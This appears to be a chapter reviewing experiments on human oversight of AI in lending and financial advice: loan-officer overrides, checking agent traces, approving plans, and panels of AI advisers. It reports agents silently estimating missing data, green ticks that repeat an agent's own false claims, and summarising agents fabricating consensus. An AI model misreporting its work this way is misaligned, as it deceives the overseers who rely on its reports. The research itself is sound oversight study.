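Bankers working alone received an average of 109 units back for each 100 they lent, which was no better than choosing at random. They received 110 with the generic model and 107 with the fair model, but would have received 120 and 115, respectively, if they had always followed the recommendations. Even when one applicant's grade was far higher than the other's, participants from both professions combined chose the recommended applicant only about 55% of the time, and their overrides didn't improve their results.

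The professionals often overrode recommendations, but they could not tell which ones to reject, and their overrides did not protect applicants from discrimination either. They followed the generic model as often as the fair one, and the generic model's lower grades for Italian applicants shifted choices against those applicants.

People who said they had relied on the AI were no more likely to have followed it. This is another reason to be cautious about the surveys of finance staff, which also rely on self-reports.

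The bankers had some reason to ignore the models, since they got no feedback after each choice and couldn't learn that the grades were useful. The models' advantage in predicting repayments may be inflated, because the researchers trained and tested them on the same 528 borrowers. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues discuss this limitation in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, the conference version of the study. Guessing how generous a stranger will be from six facts is also not much like reading a credit file. In follow-up interviews, professionals said they could judge individual circumstances better than an AI, and they asked for feedback and for guidance on when to override it.

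### When loan officers have nothing to add

Whether an override helps depends largely on whether the reviewer has information the system lacks. Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, studied a case in which reviewers had no such information. They asked 150 loan officers, underwriters and processors to approve or deny applications based on real loans, with a bonus of $0.10 for each correct decision. An AI model had already extracted everything useful from the application, so the reviewers' own reading could not improve its prediction.

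Some specialists saw the model's full risk score, others saw only whether the score was above or below a threshold, and the rest had no AI help. Specialists who saw only whether the score was above or below 50% were 4 percentage points more accurate than those with the full score and 6 points more accurate than those without AI. They also decided about 7% faster than those with the full score. Thresholds of 30% and 70% did not work as well.

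Giving people less information helped because they misused the full score. For example, an officer might deny a loan that the score narrowly favoured because something in the application looked unappealing. In this experiment, the score already included that detail, so the officer would be counting it twice. Showing a plain "yes" instead of the score made that mistake less likely. People who thought they had little private insight into the applications gained more from the AI, as did those with less experience in the industry.

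This design would be poor for catching mismatches, because a reviewer who sees only "suitable: yes" has nothing to compare with the retiree's instruction. Simplifying the output makes sense when the system has all the relevant information and people tend to misuse it. In the retiree's case, the system has lost some of that information, and the reviewer may be able to restore it.

### When they know something the AI doesn't

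Loan officers at a Chinese small-business lender did have extra information. In *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) analysed loans that the lender approved in 2024. Its AI used more than 20,000 variables to recommend whether to approve a loan, and at what amount, interest rate and term. A loan officer then met online for about 30 minutes with the applicant and the employee who had handled the application, and made the final decision.

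In 61% of the approved loans, the officer had overridden a recommendation to deny. The data exclude applications that officers turned down, so 61% is not the share of the AI's decisions that they reversed. Suppose the AI recommends approving 100 of 1,000 applications and denying the other 900, and officers approve 90 of the 100 and 140 of the 900. Overrides then make up 61% of the 230 approved loans, but officers have reversed only 16% of the recommendations to deny. The lender also wanted overrides. It had brought officers back in 2023 after a cap on interest rates led the AI to reject so many applicants that the business could not grow.

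Across all approved loans, the officers' changes made little difference to profit on average. They lowered profit by about 0.5% of the amount lent, or 1,500 yuan on a loan of 300,000, compared with the estimated profit on the AI's terms. The median effect was close to zero, and officers improved on the AI's terms in 52% of cases. The study was not an experiment, and nobody can observe what the same loans would have earned on other terms. *The value of Man in AI and Man*, a presentation of the same research, lists the assumptions behind the estimate, including that the risk of default would have been similar under either set of terms.

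The average hides large differences between cases. Officers added more value when their notes recorded information that is hard to put into a database, such as an explanation for a lawsuit or a promise of support from the borrower's family. This mattered most when they overrode a denial. They did worse with unfamiliar industries, at peak hours and in the half hour before dinner. They also did worse when they had a personal connection to the borrower, and late on Fridays, when they may have been trying to meet weekly targets. Complexity and tiredness explained more of the variation than either outside information or conflicting incentives.

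In July 2024 the lender began to count defaults explicitly when evaluating its officers. Afterwards, hard-to-record information added more value, and most of the incentive problems shrank, but complexity and tiredness did more damage. Better incentives can motivate reviewers to look harder, but tired reviewers may not be able to.

Two studies with random assignment provide stronger evidence that human judgement can add to a machine's assessment. *Second Opinions* used data from the American lending platform LendingClub, which randomly selected some borrowers for human verification. The reviewers raised interest rates, and their increases predicted later defaults beyond what the AI had predicted. In an earlier trial, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, gave half of a group of lenders a slider for adjusting a machine-generated credit score. According to Chen and colleagues,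 lenders with the slider reduced their credit risk more, especially with private clients who had no social media accounts, presumably because the machine had less information about them.

A firm may also be able to improve overrides by changing what it asks of its staff. Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a field experiment by Tian Lu in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to evaluate AI recommendations critically. The gain in accuracy suggests that the officers had useful knowledge they weren't otherwise applying, and had not merely become more suspicious. The account comes from the university's news service, which has an interest in presenting the result favourably. In investment advice, *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025) reports a field experiment at a large European savings bank in which a banker had the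 final say over AI recommendations. The results went against the worry that people would override the AI inefficiently.

These systems all predicted repayment or investment performance, and none passed work between language-model agents. A trial registered by Su et al. (2025), *Humans + AI in Commercial Banking*, is somewhat closer to an agent workflow. The researchers plan to adapt general-purpose AI models with a bank's past lending data, give the resulting assistant to randomly chosen loan officers, and compare these officers with officers working alone and with the assistant alone. They also plan to examine when officers follow or ignore the assistant's advice, including when it is less accurate.

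## Experiments on checking, approving and correcting an agent's work

Researchers have run experiments in which people supervise general-purpose language-model agents. Most tasks, such as searching the web, booking trips or writing short programs, had nothing to do with money. None of the studies tested a chain of specialised financial agents. But participants read traces, approved plans, answered requests for confirmation and tried to correct mistakes, which is much of what a reviewer in the retiree's workflow would do.

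People can step in before, during and after an agent's work. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced software developers, who set limits for agents in advance, planned with them, watched them work and reviewed the results. The retiree sees only a finished memo, and so can only review the result.

### Errors missed in long traces

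Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues published their three studies in February 2026, each with 12 participants who worked for a large technology firm. Participants used Magentic-UI, Microsoft's interface for a web-browsing agent, which displays the agent's plan, a description of every action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots. In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once: ordering a pizza, collecting all the tuna appetizers from a recipe site, and working out how much a family of four would save with annual passes to an aquarium.

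Participants and the agent together got 16 of the 31 completed attempts wrong, including ten of the twelve aquarium calculations. In six of those ten, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three of the six participants noticed, but none of them got the right answer. In the pizza task, one participant added two side dishes. The trace listed three items in the basket and the participant believed it, although the basket held only two.

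Participants found the traces long and repetitive. Many looked mainly at the final answer, or investigated only when something in it seemed odd. One saw that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website and said, "I'm just gonna trust it." Waiting for something to seem odd would not help the retiree, whose memo looks normal.

### Goals that change during the task

Some of the aquarium answers were hard to mark. Ticket prices varied by day, and of the three participants who addressed this, one wanted a calculation based on the average price, one on the highest and one on weekends only. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price, and only two participants noticed. For a different museum, it consistently assumed that the family lived in the state. It chose the easier option in both cases, since the aquarium's site required users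 to tick a box to claim residency and the museum's page listed all the prices together.

Participants also changed their minds during the task. Some added dishes after seeing the menu, and others wanted the results in a new format. One received five of the six relevant recipes, noticed that one was missing and decided that five was good enough. A reviewer comparing these outputs with the original instructions would have flagged some that satisfied the user and passed others that no longer matched what the user wanted.

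The retiree might likewise learn from a draft that £600 a month requires more risk than she expected, and decide that £400 would be enough.

### Flowchart, citations or specification

For the second study, the researchers prepared three shorter displays by hand as alternatives to the long trace, which remained available beside each one. The flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. The citation display explained the answer in a short text with links to screenshots. The specification listed the requirements for a correct answer, marked which ones the agent had met, and then listed the agent's assumptions.

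Participants judged three finished answers with each display, two wrong and one right. They could also say that they had too little information, and the researchers accepted that response as correct for some tasks.

| Display | Correct judgements of wrong answers | Correct judgements of right answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
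| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

The specification did best but took longest. However, each display had its own tasks, which may explain some of the difference, and the accuracy figures come from only 12 judgements per display.

Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent had approached the task sensibly. One wrote that "the overall process looks quite reasonable". A flowchart can show that the agent visited the right kind of website and then compared prices, but not that it misread one of them. Other participants were reassured by seeing evidence, such as a highlighted screenshot, without confirming that it supported the answer. In the FCA's credit experiment, people likewise caught fewer errors of judgement when the letter stated the lender's rule. The retiree's workflow would also look sound in a flowchart, because a good adviser follows the same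 steps: interviewing the client, setting a risk level, choosing funds and writing a memo.

When the display left out the process altogether, some participants could not see how the specification's separate items fitted together, and they went back to the full trace more often than with the other displays. Participants asked to rank all four options for checking an answer put the full trace first on average, even though it was the least liked overall.

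### Faster, more confident and no better at finding errors

The final interface therefore attached the specification to the trace. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if this was unknown, and a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Clicking a requirement or an assumption took the user to the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with the standard one. Half the answers in each set were wrong. Participants could search the web freely and had a soft limit of five minutes per answer.

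The researchers reported the results as Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations, with a correction for small samples:

g = [1 − 3 / (4f − 1)] × (M₁ − M₂) / s

M₁ and M₂ are the averages with the new and old interfaces, s is their pooled standard deviation, and f is the number of observations minus two. When participants correctly identified a wrong answer, they took 229.6 seconds on average with the new interface and 270.8 with the old one. With s at 61.7 seconds, the difference is −0.67 standard deviations, or −0.65 after the correction for 26 observations. For the overall comparisons, the researchers used a version of this measure that accounts for each person having used both interfaces.

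| Measure | Old interface | New interface | g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all answers | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time, all answers | 233 s | 221 s | −0.29 | −1.95 to 1.26 |
| Time when an error was found | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence when an error was missed (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers (54%) with each interface. Accuracy was slightly higher with the new interface only because participants wrongly rejected none of the right answers, compared with two with the old interface.

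The gain in speed is uncertain because its interval includes zero. The rise in misplaced confidence is larger, but its interval only just excludes zero. If confidence follows a bell curve, a g of 0.85 means that about four in five people who missed an error with the new interface were more confident than the average person who missed one with the old. The real uncertainty in both results is probably greater, because the intervals were calculated as if every answer were independent, although the same people gave several.

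The green ticks may have added to the false confidence, because the display also ticked requirements that the agent's trace wrongly recorded as met. Participants also tended to check the parts that were easy to verify, such as the arithmetic, and to miss errors elsewhere. Some repeated the whole task themselves on the web, which may have narrowed the difference between the interfaces. Several said they would not do this in everyday life, so a busy reviewer could do worse than 54%.

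### Where checking breaks down

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) recorded step by step what people did before they missed an error, which a detection rate doesn't show. The 36 participants, who had at least basic programming skills, used a coding agent to write six short functions. In two of the six, the agent's code contained a silent defect, meaning that it passed the supplied tests but broke one of the requirements. Participants knew that the tests covered only basic functions.

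They fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. The table shows how far they got.

| Stage reached | Cases (of 71) |
|---|---|
| Did some check beyond the supplied tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk connected with the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed the other two defects by working directly on the code. Almost everyone did some checking, and most of those who recognised a defect could fix it. The most common failure was making general checks that were unlikely to expose the defect.

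One function was supposed to add up a member's charges and subtract refunds, but the agent's code ignored the refunds. Running the supplied example again, or asking the agent to "check" its work, might not reveal this. Entering a $50 charge and a $50 refund would reveal it, because the code would return $50 instead of zero. To think of that test, a person has to ask what could be wrong with this particular code.

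Confidence was again a poor guide to whether participants had caught a defect. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed one, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Time spent was more informative. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on defects they fixed and 5.8 minutes on those they missed. Beginner programmers fixed 17% of the defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, but experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. If the same holds in finance, a reviewer who understands portfolios will be more useful than one whose main experience is with agents.

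After three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had performed, and the share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. Their checks were better targeted, though no more frequent. Practice could explain some of the improvement, and the study had no comparison group without feedback. A visible failure also seemed to make people more alert, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a failed test, but one of 11 when a correct result came in between. The second figure comes from six people, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat the fading effect as suggestive.

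### Approving a plan before the work starts

People can also inspect an agent's plan before the agent acts. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 online participants and six everyday tasks. The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model that was already old, and worked in a simulation, so no money moved.

Some participants could edit the plan before the agent started, some could supervise each action as it happened, some could do both, and the rest could do neither. Those supervising could approve an action, give feedback or specify a different action. A pilot study with nine people had sorted the tasks into high and low risk. The table shows how often each task ended with the correct result.

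| Task | Perceived risk | Initial plan | No involvement | Edited plan | Supervised actions | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two currency trades | High | Flawed | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
| Credit card repayment | High | Flawed | 78% | 66% | 72% | 75% |
| Television repair booking | High | Flawed | 44% | 36% | 42% | 52% |
| Alarm setting | Low | Correct | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
| Flight booking | Low | Correct | 98% | 92% | 91% | 90% |
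| Trip to Japan | Low | Correct | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |

Averaged over the three high-risk tasks, success was 41% with no involvement and 47% with both kinds of involvement. For the low-risk tasks, the figures were 66% and 65%, respectively. These averages can't show how risk itself affects oversight, because every high-risk task started with a flawed plan and every low-risk task with a correct one.

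Participants trusted most of the plans. Of the 127 who could not edit them, about 13% on average distrusted the flawed plans, and about the same share distrusted the correct ones. If distrust counts as rejection, their detection and false-alarm rates were equal, giving a d′ of zero, which means they did not distinguish flawed plans from correct ones. Trusting a flawed plan was not always a mistake, since the credit card repayment usually succeeded anyway. But the currency trades never succeeded unless the plan was changed, and 80% to 89% of these participants trusted the flawed trading plan.

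Being able to edit or supervise didn't make people's trust more accurate overall, and editing made it less accurate in the alarm task. People who perceived more risk trusted the plans less, but they were no better at telling which plans deserved trust. He et al. suspect that the plans misled people by looking plausible, since they were neatly numbered and covered most of what the task required. Involvement also made the work more demanding and lowered people's confidence, though the lower confidence may not be a drawback because so much of that confidence was misplaced.

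### Edits that repaired plans and edits that damaged them

The user wanted to buy 10,000 euros and then sell 5,000 dollars, but the currency plan put both trades into one main step. The agent could carry out only one action per main step, so it bought the euros and stopped. Participants had learned this rule in a tutorial and had a "split step" button that would fix the plan. Between 10% and 13% of those who could edit the plan ended up with both trades.

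Participants who could only supervise the actions never got both trades, because they could not add a step once the agent had started. About 56% of them still trusted the outcome, and the rest had no way to act on any doubts they had. An approval screen for a financial workflow could have the same weakness if it let users approve or reject the work but not return to the stage that caused the problem.

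Editing did the most harm where the plan was already correct. In the alarm task, the plan's average quality fell from 5.0 out of 5 to between 4.3 and 4.8, and fewer alarms ended up correct. Across all tasks, participants deleted steps 394 times, added them 183 times and split them 126 times.

Participants may have caused some of this "damage" while trying to help. In the alarm task, the user wanted to replace a 7:30 morning alarm with one at 8:00 in the evening, which could look like a slip. In the flight task, the user asked for a return trip tomorrow for a meeting "next Wednesday". The study counted following the literal instruction as correct in both cases. A human assistant would probably have asked the user what they meant, but participants could not.

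Supervising the agent's actions helped most with the trip to Japan, where it raised the success rate from 6% to 23%. The plan was correct, but the agent tended to choose a route that did not match the request. The person could catch this error by comparing the chosen route with the written request.

### When an agent should ask for confirmation

Supervising every action is slow, and waiting until the end can mean redoing a lot of work. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, looked for the best compromise. They first watched eight people use commercial agents and found a recurring pattern:

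1. **Confirm:** the person compares the result with what they expected.
2. **Diagnose:** if it is wrong, they go back through the steps from the beginning to find the first error.
3. **Correct:** they tell the agent what to change.
4. **Redo:** the agent repeats the work from the faulty step onwards.

There were exceptions when results had no clear right answer, such as a hotel that cost slightly more but had better transport. People who knew a task well also skipped steps when looking for the error. When a mistake seemed minor, some people repaired the finished file themselves, as an adviser might replace "moderate" with "cautious" in the retiree's memo.

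The researchers turned this pattern into a scheduling rule. Suppose a person has confirmed everything up to step i, and the agent could next stop for a check after step j. The expected time needed from there to finish the task correctly is

T(i, j) = c + P × V(j) + Σ qₘ × [(m − i) × d + k + (j − m + 1) × r + V(m − 1)]

Here c is the time a check takes and P is the probability that every step since i is right. The sum runs over the steps m from i + 1 to j, and qₘ is the probability that the first error is in step m. Inspecting a step takes time d, explaining a correction takes k and redoing a step takes r. V is the shortest expected time from a given step to the end. A program works backwards from the last step and chooses the checks that keep the total expected time as short as possible. Less reliable steps and slower repairs lead to more frequent checks. At the 87.5% accuracy per step that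 the researchers used for online shopping, an eight-step task would be free of errors only 34% of the time.

They tested the rule on 48 people from a university community, who did simulated shopping, image-editing and cooking-game tasks. Each person did every type of task once with the scheduled checks and once with a check only at the end. The scheduled checks cut the average time from 265 to 229 seconds, or 13.5%, and 39 of the 48 participants preferred them. They reduced the time by about 29% when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when the error came late.

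Six of each participant's seven trials contained an error. Extra checks only add time when a run has no errors, so the average saving would be smaller with a more reliable agent. The rule also assumes that agents never recover from a mistake unaided. *When to Intervene?* (2026) collects 1,259 agent traces that record when errors began, whether the agent showed signs of recognising them and whether it recovered. These traces could help researchers relax that assumption.

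A more serious limitation for financial use is that the rule assumes people always recognise an error when they check. The study measured how long people took but not how many errors they caught. Suppose each of the retiree's four stages is right 98% of the time, a check takes 60 seconds, inspecting a stage takes 30 seconds and rerunning one takes 60 seconds. Ignoring k, which doesn't affect the choice, the formula gives 83 seconds for a single check of the memo and about 135 seconds with an extra check after the profile stage. The rule would therefore skip the check after the profile stage, where her loss limit disappeared.

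At £60 an hour, the extra 52 seconds cost about 87p. If a missed fault costs £1,500 on average, as in the earlier calculation, a 2% chance of one at the profile stage means an expected loss of £30. If such faults can't be seen in the final memo, the extra check would pay for itself by catching 3% of them. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that checking has drawbacks besides the time it takes, and recommend compulsory checks before high-stakes actions however accurate the agent is thought to be.

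### Correcting a spreadsheet one step at a time

In the study closest to finance, *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*, Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026) built and tested PISTA, an agent for Microsoft Excel. Before starting, PISTA lists decisions the user may want to change, such as how to handle missing values. It then pauses whenever it changes data or formulas, or makes a choice that affects later steps. At each pause, it shows the formula, the cells involved and an explanation. Users can ask questions or correct that step alone. If later steps depend on the correction, PISTA reruns them in a new branch and keeps the old version for comparison.

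Sixteen people, mostly graduate students with some financial analytics professionals, did one task with PISTA and one with a version of the same agent that delivered only a finished spreadsheet. The tasks involved calculating prices from a lookup table and weighting revenue by probability. With PISTA, participants explained more fully what the agent had done, felt more in control and needed shorter instructions to change something (13 words on average, compared with 28).

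The work itself was hardly better with PISTA. Participants met 53% of the requirements with it and 50% without it. Sessions averaged 2.12 detected problems with PISTA and 1.75 without, but the paper reports no significant difference, and the count includes problems found by the software. Nobody planted a known number of errors, so detection rates can't be calculated. Sabouri and colleagues conclude that oversight requires taking part in the work as it happens, which is a stronger claim than their results support.

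Participants also trusted PISTA more. One said that because of this trust, they "didn't feel the need to be as thorough". Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested a very different interface and also found that confidence rose while accuracy barely changed.

### The retiree's memo in each design

Nobody has tested these designs on a case like the retiree's, so what follows is an illustration. Each design would show her something different.

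| Design | What she might see | How she could still miss the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Full trace | "Maximum loss: 10%" and, many lines later, "Risk level: moderate" | She stops reading before the second entry |
| Flowchart | Interview, risk profile, portfolio, memo | The steps look sensible |
| Requirements | "Loss within client's limit", with a green tick | The tick repeats the agents' own mistake |
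| Plan approval | "Set a risk level and choose funds to match" | Nothing has gone wrong yet |
| Check after the profile stage | "Maximum loss of 10% recorded as moderate risk. Continue?" | She thinks "moderate" is a fair description |

The requirements display would protect her much better if it set the tick by automatically comparing her original limit with the projected loss. The tick would then become a red cross, whatever the agents had written in the trace.

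A list of the agents' assumptions could help with the preference she never stated. If it included "any shortfall in the £600 a month will come out of capital", she could say whether that counted towards her limit. The agents would have to recognise that they had made this assumption, and she would have to find it among the others.

Step-by-step correction suits her case well. She could restore the 10% limit at the profile stage, and the software would rerun the portfolio and memo in a new branch. Before choosing, she could compare the original portfolio with the new one, which would hold fewer shares. She could also make the portfolio worse, as participants did with the alarm plan. If she deleted the remaining shares because they made her nervous, she might lose some of the income she had asked for.

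Even with only the finished memo, she could ask, "How many pounds could I lose if shares fell by 30% and bonds by 5%?" The answer would be £35,000, which she could compare with the limit she already knows. This is similar to testing a charge with an equal refund. It is a better question than "Is this suitable for me?", which is like asking a coding agent to check its own work and would probably get a reassuring answer about moderate risk.

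## Experiments with several AI advisers

If three risk agents all approved the retiree's portfolio, she would probably feel safer than if only one did. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) tested what people infer from such agreement, using prediction tasks with known answers and no client.

### One, three or five advisers

The researchers recruited 348 people through a Japanese crowdsourcing site and gave each person 50 cases from one of three prediction tasks. Some predicted whether an American earned more than $50,000 a year, using profiles from around 1994. Others predicted whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to meet their partner again. Participants made a first prediction, read the advice and made a final prediction. In the main study, 260 people each had one, three or five advisers.

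The advisers were decision trees, like the algorithm in the FCA's credit experiment. Each tree got 35 of the 50 cases right, or 70%. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, wrote a short explanation of each prediction based on the three features that had influenced it most. Participants were right 64% of the time before seeing any advice, so a single adviser was only slightly more accurate than they were.

In the income task, final accuracy was significantly higher with three advisers (73.7%) than with one (70.6%), but five advisers were not significantly better than one. The dating task showed the same pattern, with median accuracy rising from 64% with one adviser to 68% with three. Panel size made no significant difference to predictions of reoffending. If the advisers had made independent errors, a majority vote would have been right 78% of the time with three advisers and 84% with five.

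Larger panels didn't clearly make people more likely to follow the advice. When participants in the income task first disagreed with the advice, they switched to it 54% of the time with one adviser, and to the majority view 64% of the time with three advisers and 60% with five. When the advice was wrong, they kept their own correct answer 49% of the time with one adviser, 38% with three and 51% with five. Each group had about 30 people, and none of these differences was significant.

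### Unanimity, one dissenter and a near-even split

The level of agreement among the advisers mattered much more than their number. The table covers income cases in which the participant's first answer differed from the majority's.

| Advisers' split | Switched to the majority | Kept a correct answer when the majority was wrong | Kept a wrong answer when the majority was right | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
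| 3 to 0 | 84% | 21% | 10% | 57% |
| 2 to 1 | 44% | 60% | 54% | 51% |
| 5 to 0 | 88% | 20% | 1% | 56% |
| 4 to 1 | 74% | 51% | 20% | 75% |
| 3 to 2 | 30% | 68% | 69% | 56% |

The third and fourth columns show the detection rate and false-alarm rate for these cases. When all five advisers agreed, people gave up four out of five of their correct answers. Across all unanimous income cases with five advisers, their confidence also rose, from 4.16 to 4.59 on a scale from 0 to 6.

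With a single dissenter in the income task, people kept half of their correct answers and still accepted most of the good advice. But only 28 people had five advisers in this task, and the fall in switching from 88% to 74% was not significant. Switching fell significantly in the reoffending task, from 67% to 38%, but people also turned down good advice, and their final accuracy when they had first disagreed with the majority dropped from 67% to 37%. The better evidence that dissent helps comes from all the cases with a 4 to 1 split, including those where the participant had agreed with the majority from the start. Final predictions in these cases were more accurate than first ones in all three tasks. With a 3 to 2 split, they did not improve significantly in any task.

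Tsuchiya and Baba suggest that one dissenter eases the pressure to conform and prompts people to think again, whereas a near-even split overloads them with conflicting opinions. One participant wrote, "Sometimes the three AIs disagreed, and it confused me." Some simple arithmetic helps to explain why the split panel was so little use. If each adviser is right 70% of the time and they make independent errors, then

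odds that the majority is right = (0.7 / 0.3)^(majority − minority)

With a 4 to 1 split, the odds that the majority is right are almost 13 to 1. With a 3 to 2 split they are 2.3 to 1, the same as for one adviser alone, so reading five explanations gives the participant no more evidence than reading one. Yet participants switched to a single adviser's answer 54% of the time and to a 3 to 2 majority's answer only 30% of the time, and they kept their wrong answers as often as their right ones. Their confidence fell from 3.79 to 3.17.

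The researchers did not control how much the advisers agreed, which weakens these comparisons. Agreement depended on the case, and profiles on which the five trees disagree are probably harder to judge than those on which they all agree.

In a second study, another 88 people saw three advisers with names, photographs of faces and a conversational tone. These human-like features made no detectable difference to accuracy or reliance. This is mildly reassuring for workflows that present their agents as a team of colleagues, although a title such as "risk manager" also implies expertise, unlike a name or a face.

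### Why agreement can be weak evidence

The same formula gives odds of almost 13 to 1 for a unanimous panel of three. A participant who disagrees with the panel is also some evidence against it, since people were right 64% of the time on their own. Allowing for that, the panel should still have been right in about 88% of disagreements. The published averages for the income task imply a much lower figure. If w is the share of these disagreements in which the unanimous panel was right, then

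0.57 ≈ 0.90 × w + 0.21 × (1 − w)

This gives a w of about 0.52, which suggests that giving in to the panel was little better than chance. The estimate is rough because it uses averages across people who each had only a few such cases.

The most likely reason is that the trees made many of the same errors. They all came from one random forest, a method that builds many trees from random selections of the same data, in this case 500 profiles. When one tree was wrong about a profile, the others would often be wrong too.

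Agents that run on one language model also share errors, as Kim and colleagues found, and letting them talk to each other can make this worse. Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, had three copies of a model answer questions, read each other's answers and revise their own over several rounds. In a comparison condition, the copies revised their answers just as often without seeing anyone else's. The researchers repeated this with three small open-weight models and calculated how many independent voters the three copies were worth:

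n = 3 / (1 + 2ρ)

ρ is the correlation between the copies' successes and failures, so n is 3 if they err independently (ρ = 0) and 1 if they are always right or wrong together (ρ = 1). On questions where the copies initially disagreed, the debating copies were worth between 1.02 and 1.07 voters after twelve rounds, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 for copies that worked alone.

Shorter, three-round debates were about one percentage point more accurate than a vote on the first answers for two of the models, and the gain for the third was inconclusive. Unanimous wrong answers were 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points more common after debate than among copies working alone. When a group started with a 2 to 1 split and ended in agreement, the original majority won 73% to 83% of the time. A reviewer who sees only the final vote would not know that one agent had initially disagreed, so the answers the agents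 gave before reading each other's may be more useful.

An agent's written reasons may not explain why it changed its answer, because it may have decided before writing them. When a copy changed its answer after reading the others, Batra and colleagues could sometimes recover the new answer before the copy had written any reasoning. This happened in 49% to 65% of such changes, depending on the model, compared with 13% to 35% when copies revised alone.

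Suppose a firm adds three checking agents to the retiree's workflow, and 10 of every 100 memos are mismatched. Each agent approves 30% of mismatched memos and 90% of sound ones. If the agents' errors are independent, 0.4% of the memos that all three approve are mismatched. If they always make the same errors, the figure is 3.6%, the same as with one agent.

Those figures are for agents that can see what the client asked for. If all three see only "Risk level: moderate", she can't tell from their approval that the limit is missing, even if the agents run on models from three different companies.

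### Showing people the argument

Instead of a vote, a workflow could show the reviewer a debate between two agents. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested this in experiments with 507 people. Two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposite statements about little-known developments in science and technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words. About half of the judges started with a mistaken belief about the general topic.

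People picked the true statement 41.3% of the time before reading the debate and 57.6% afterwards. When they instead questioned a single AI that argued for one statement, true or false, their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing, so merely making people doubt their beliefs would also have raised their score. Combining several judges' answers in a weighted vote raised accuracy more, from 45.8% to 65.3%.

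TradingAgents already has agents argue for and against an investment, and a reviewer could read that exchange. Whether it would help the retiree depends on what the agents argue about. They could argue well about whether the funds are good investments without ever mentioning her limit, but they would have to address it if the question were whether this portfolio could lose more than £20,000 in three years.

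The reviewer may get only a summary of the debate, which can hide disagreement. In *Towards Mitigating Fabricated Consensus*, Masłowski and Chudziak (2026) simulated a committee of agents dividing a fixed crisis budget. When a language model summarized the discussion, the record supported only 29% of the summary's sentences in high-conflict runs and 18% in low-conflict runs. They added a step that checks every sentence against the record and asks for corrections. If fewer than 95% of the sentences are supported after three attempts, the system publishes a report of the disagreement instead of a recommendation.

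The researchers then showed 33 people, mostly students and graduates in technical subjects, the record of a deadlocked debate and both kinds of report. Twenty-five judged the report of the disagreement more faithful to the evidence. It also received higher trust ratings, averaging 3.27 out of 5 compared with 2.45 for the invented compromise. In another scenario, about allocating energy, trust was similar for both. The study didn't test whether the report of the disagreement helped people make better decisions.

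Whether a flawed summary was approved depended heavily on which model checked it. A small model checking its own summaries approved unsound compromises 85.6% of the time, while a stronger model rejected 63.3% of the summaries that tried to reconcile irreconcilable positions. Even a perfect checker of this kind would compare the summary only with the agents' own record, so it could preserve a cautious agent's objection but not restore a limit lost before the discussion began.

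### Goals and conflicts on one screen

Zhou (2025), in *OrchVis*, who also led the study of when agents should pause for confirmation, designed an interface that starts from the user's goals. It works in four steps:

1. The user describes a task, and a coordinating agent turns the description into a hierarchy of goals. The user can edit the goals and their limits before any work starts.
2. The coordinating agent assigns the goals to specialised sub-agents according to their tools and past performance.
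3. As results come in, a verifier compares them with conditions that software can check, and the screen shows progress on each goal.
4. If results conflict, the screen highlights the goals and sub-agents involved and suggests repairs, with their predicted costs and risks. Only the affected work pauses.

The paper's example is a trip to San Francisco in which the outbound flight clashes with an evening show. The user sees the clash and the suggested fixes without reading what each sub-agent did. The single-agent interfaces that researchers have tested also listed requirements, but OrchVis asks the user to confirm the goals first and shows where two agents' results conflict.

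The retiree's goals could include "lose no more than £20,000" and "receive £600 a month". If a portfolio met the first goal but not the second, she would see that the two conflict and could decide which to relax. But the verifier can check her loss limit only if the first step records it correctly.

The verifier also gives each goal a score:

S = (hard conditions met / all hard conditions) + λ × (soft conditions met / all soft conditions)

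Hard conditions are requirements, soft conditions are preferences, and λ is the weight given to the preferences. Suppose an investor has three hard conditions and two soft ones, and λ is 0.5. A portfolio that breaks her loss limit but meets every other condition scores 0.67 + 0.5 = 1.17. A portfolio that meets all three hard conditions but neither soft one scores 1. Ranking by this score would therefore favour the portfolio that breaks her loss limit. The verifier separately reports whether each goal has been achieved, and a financial version should put that result first.

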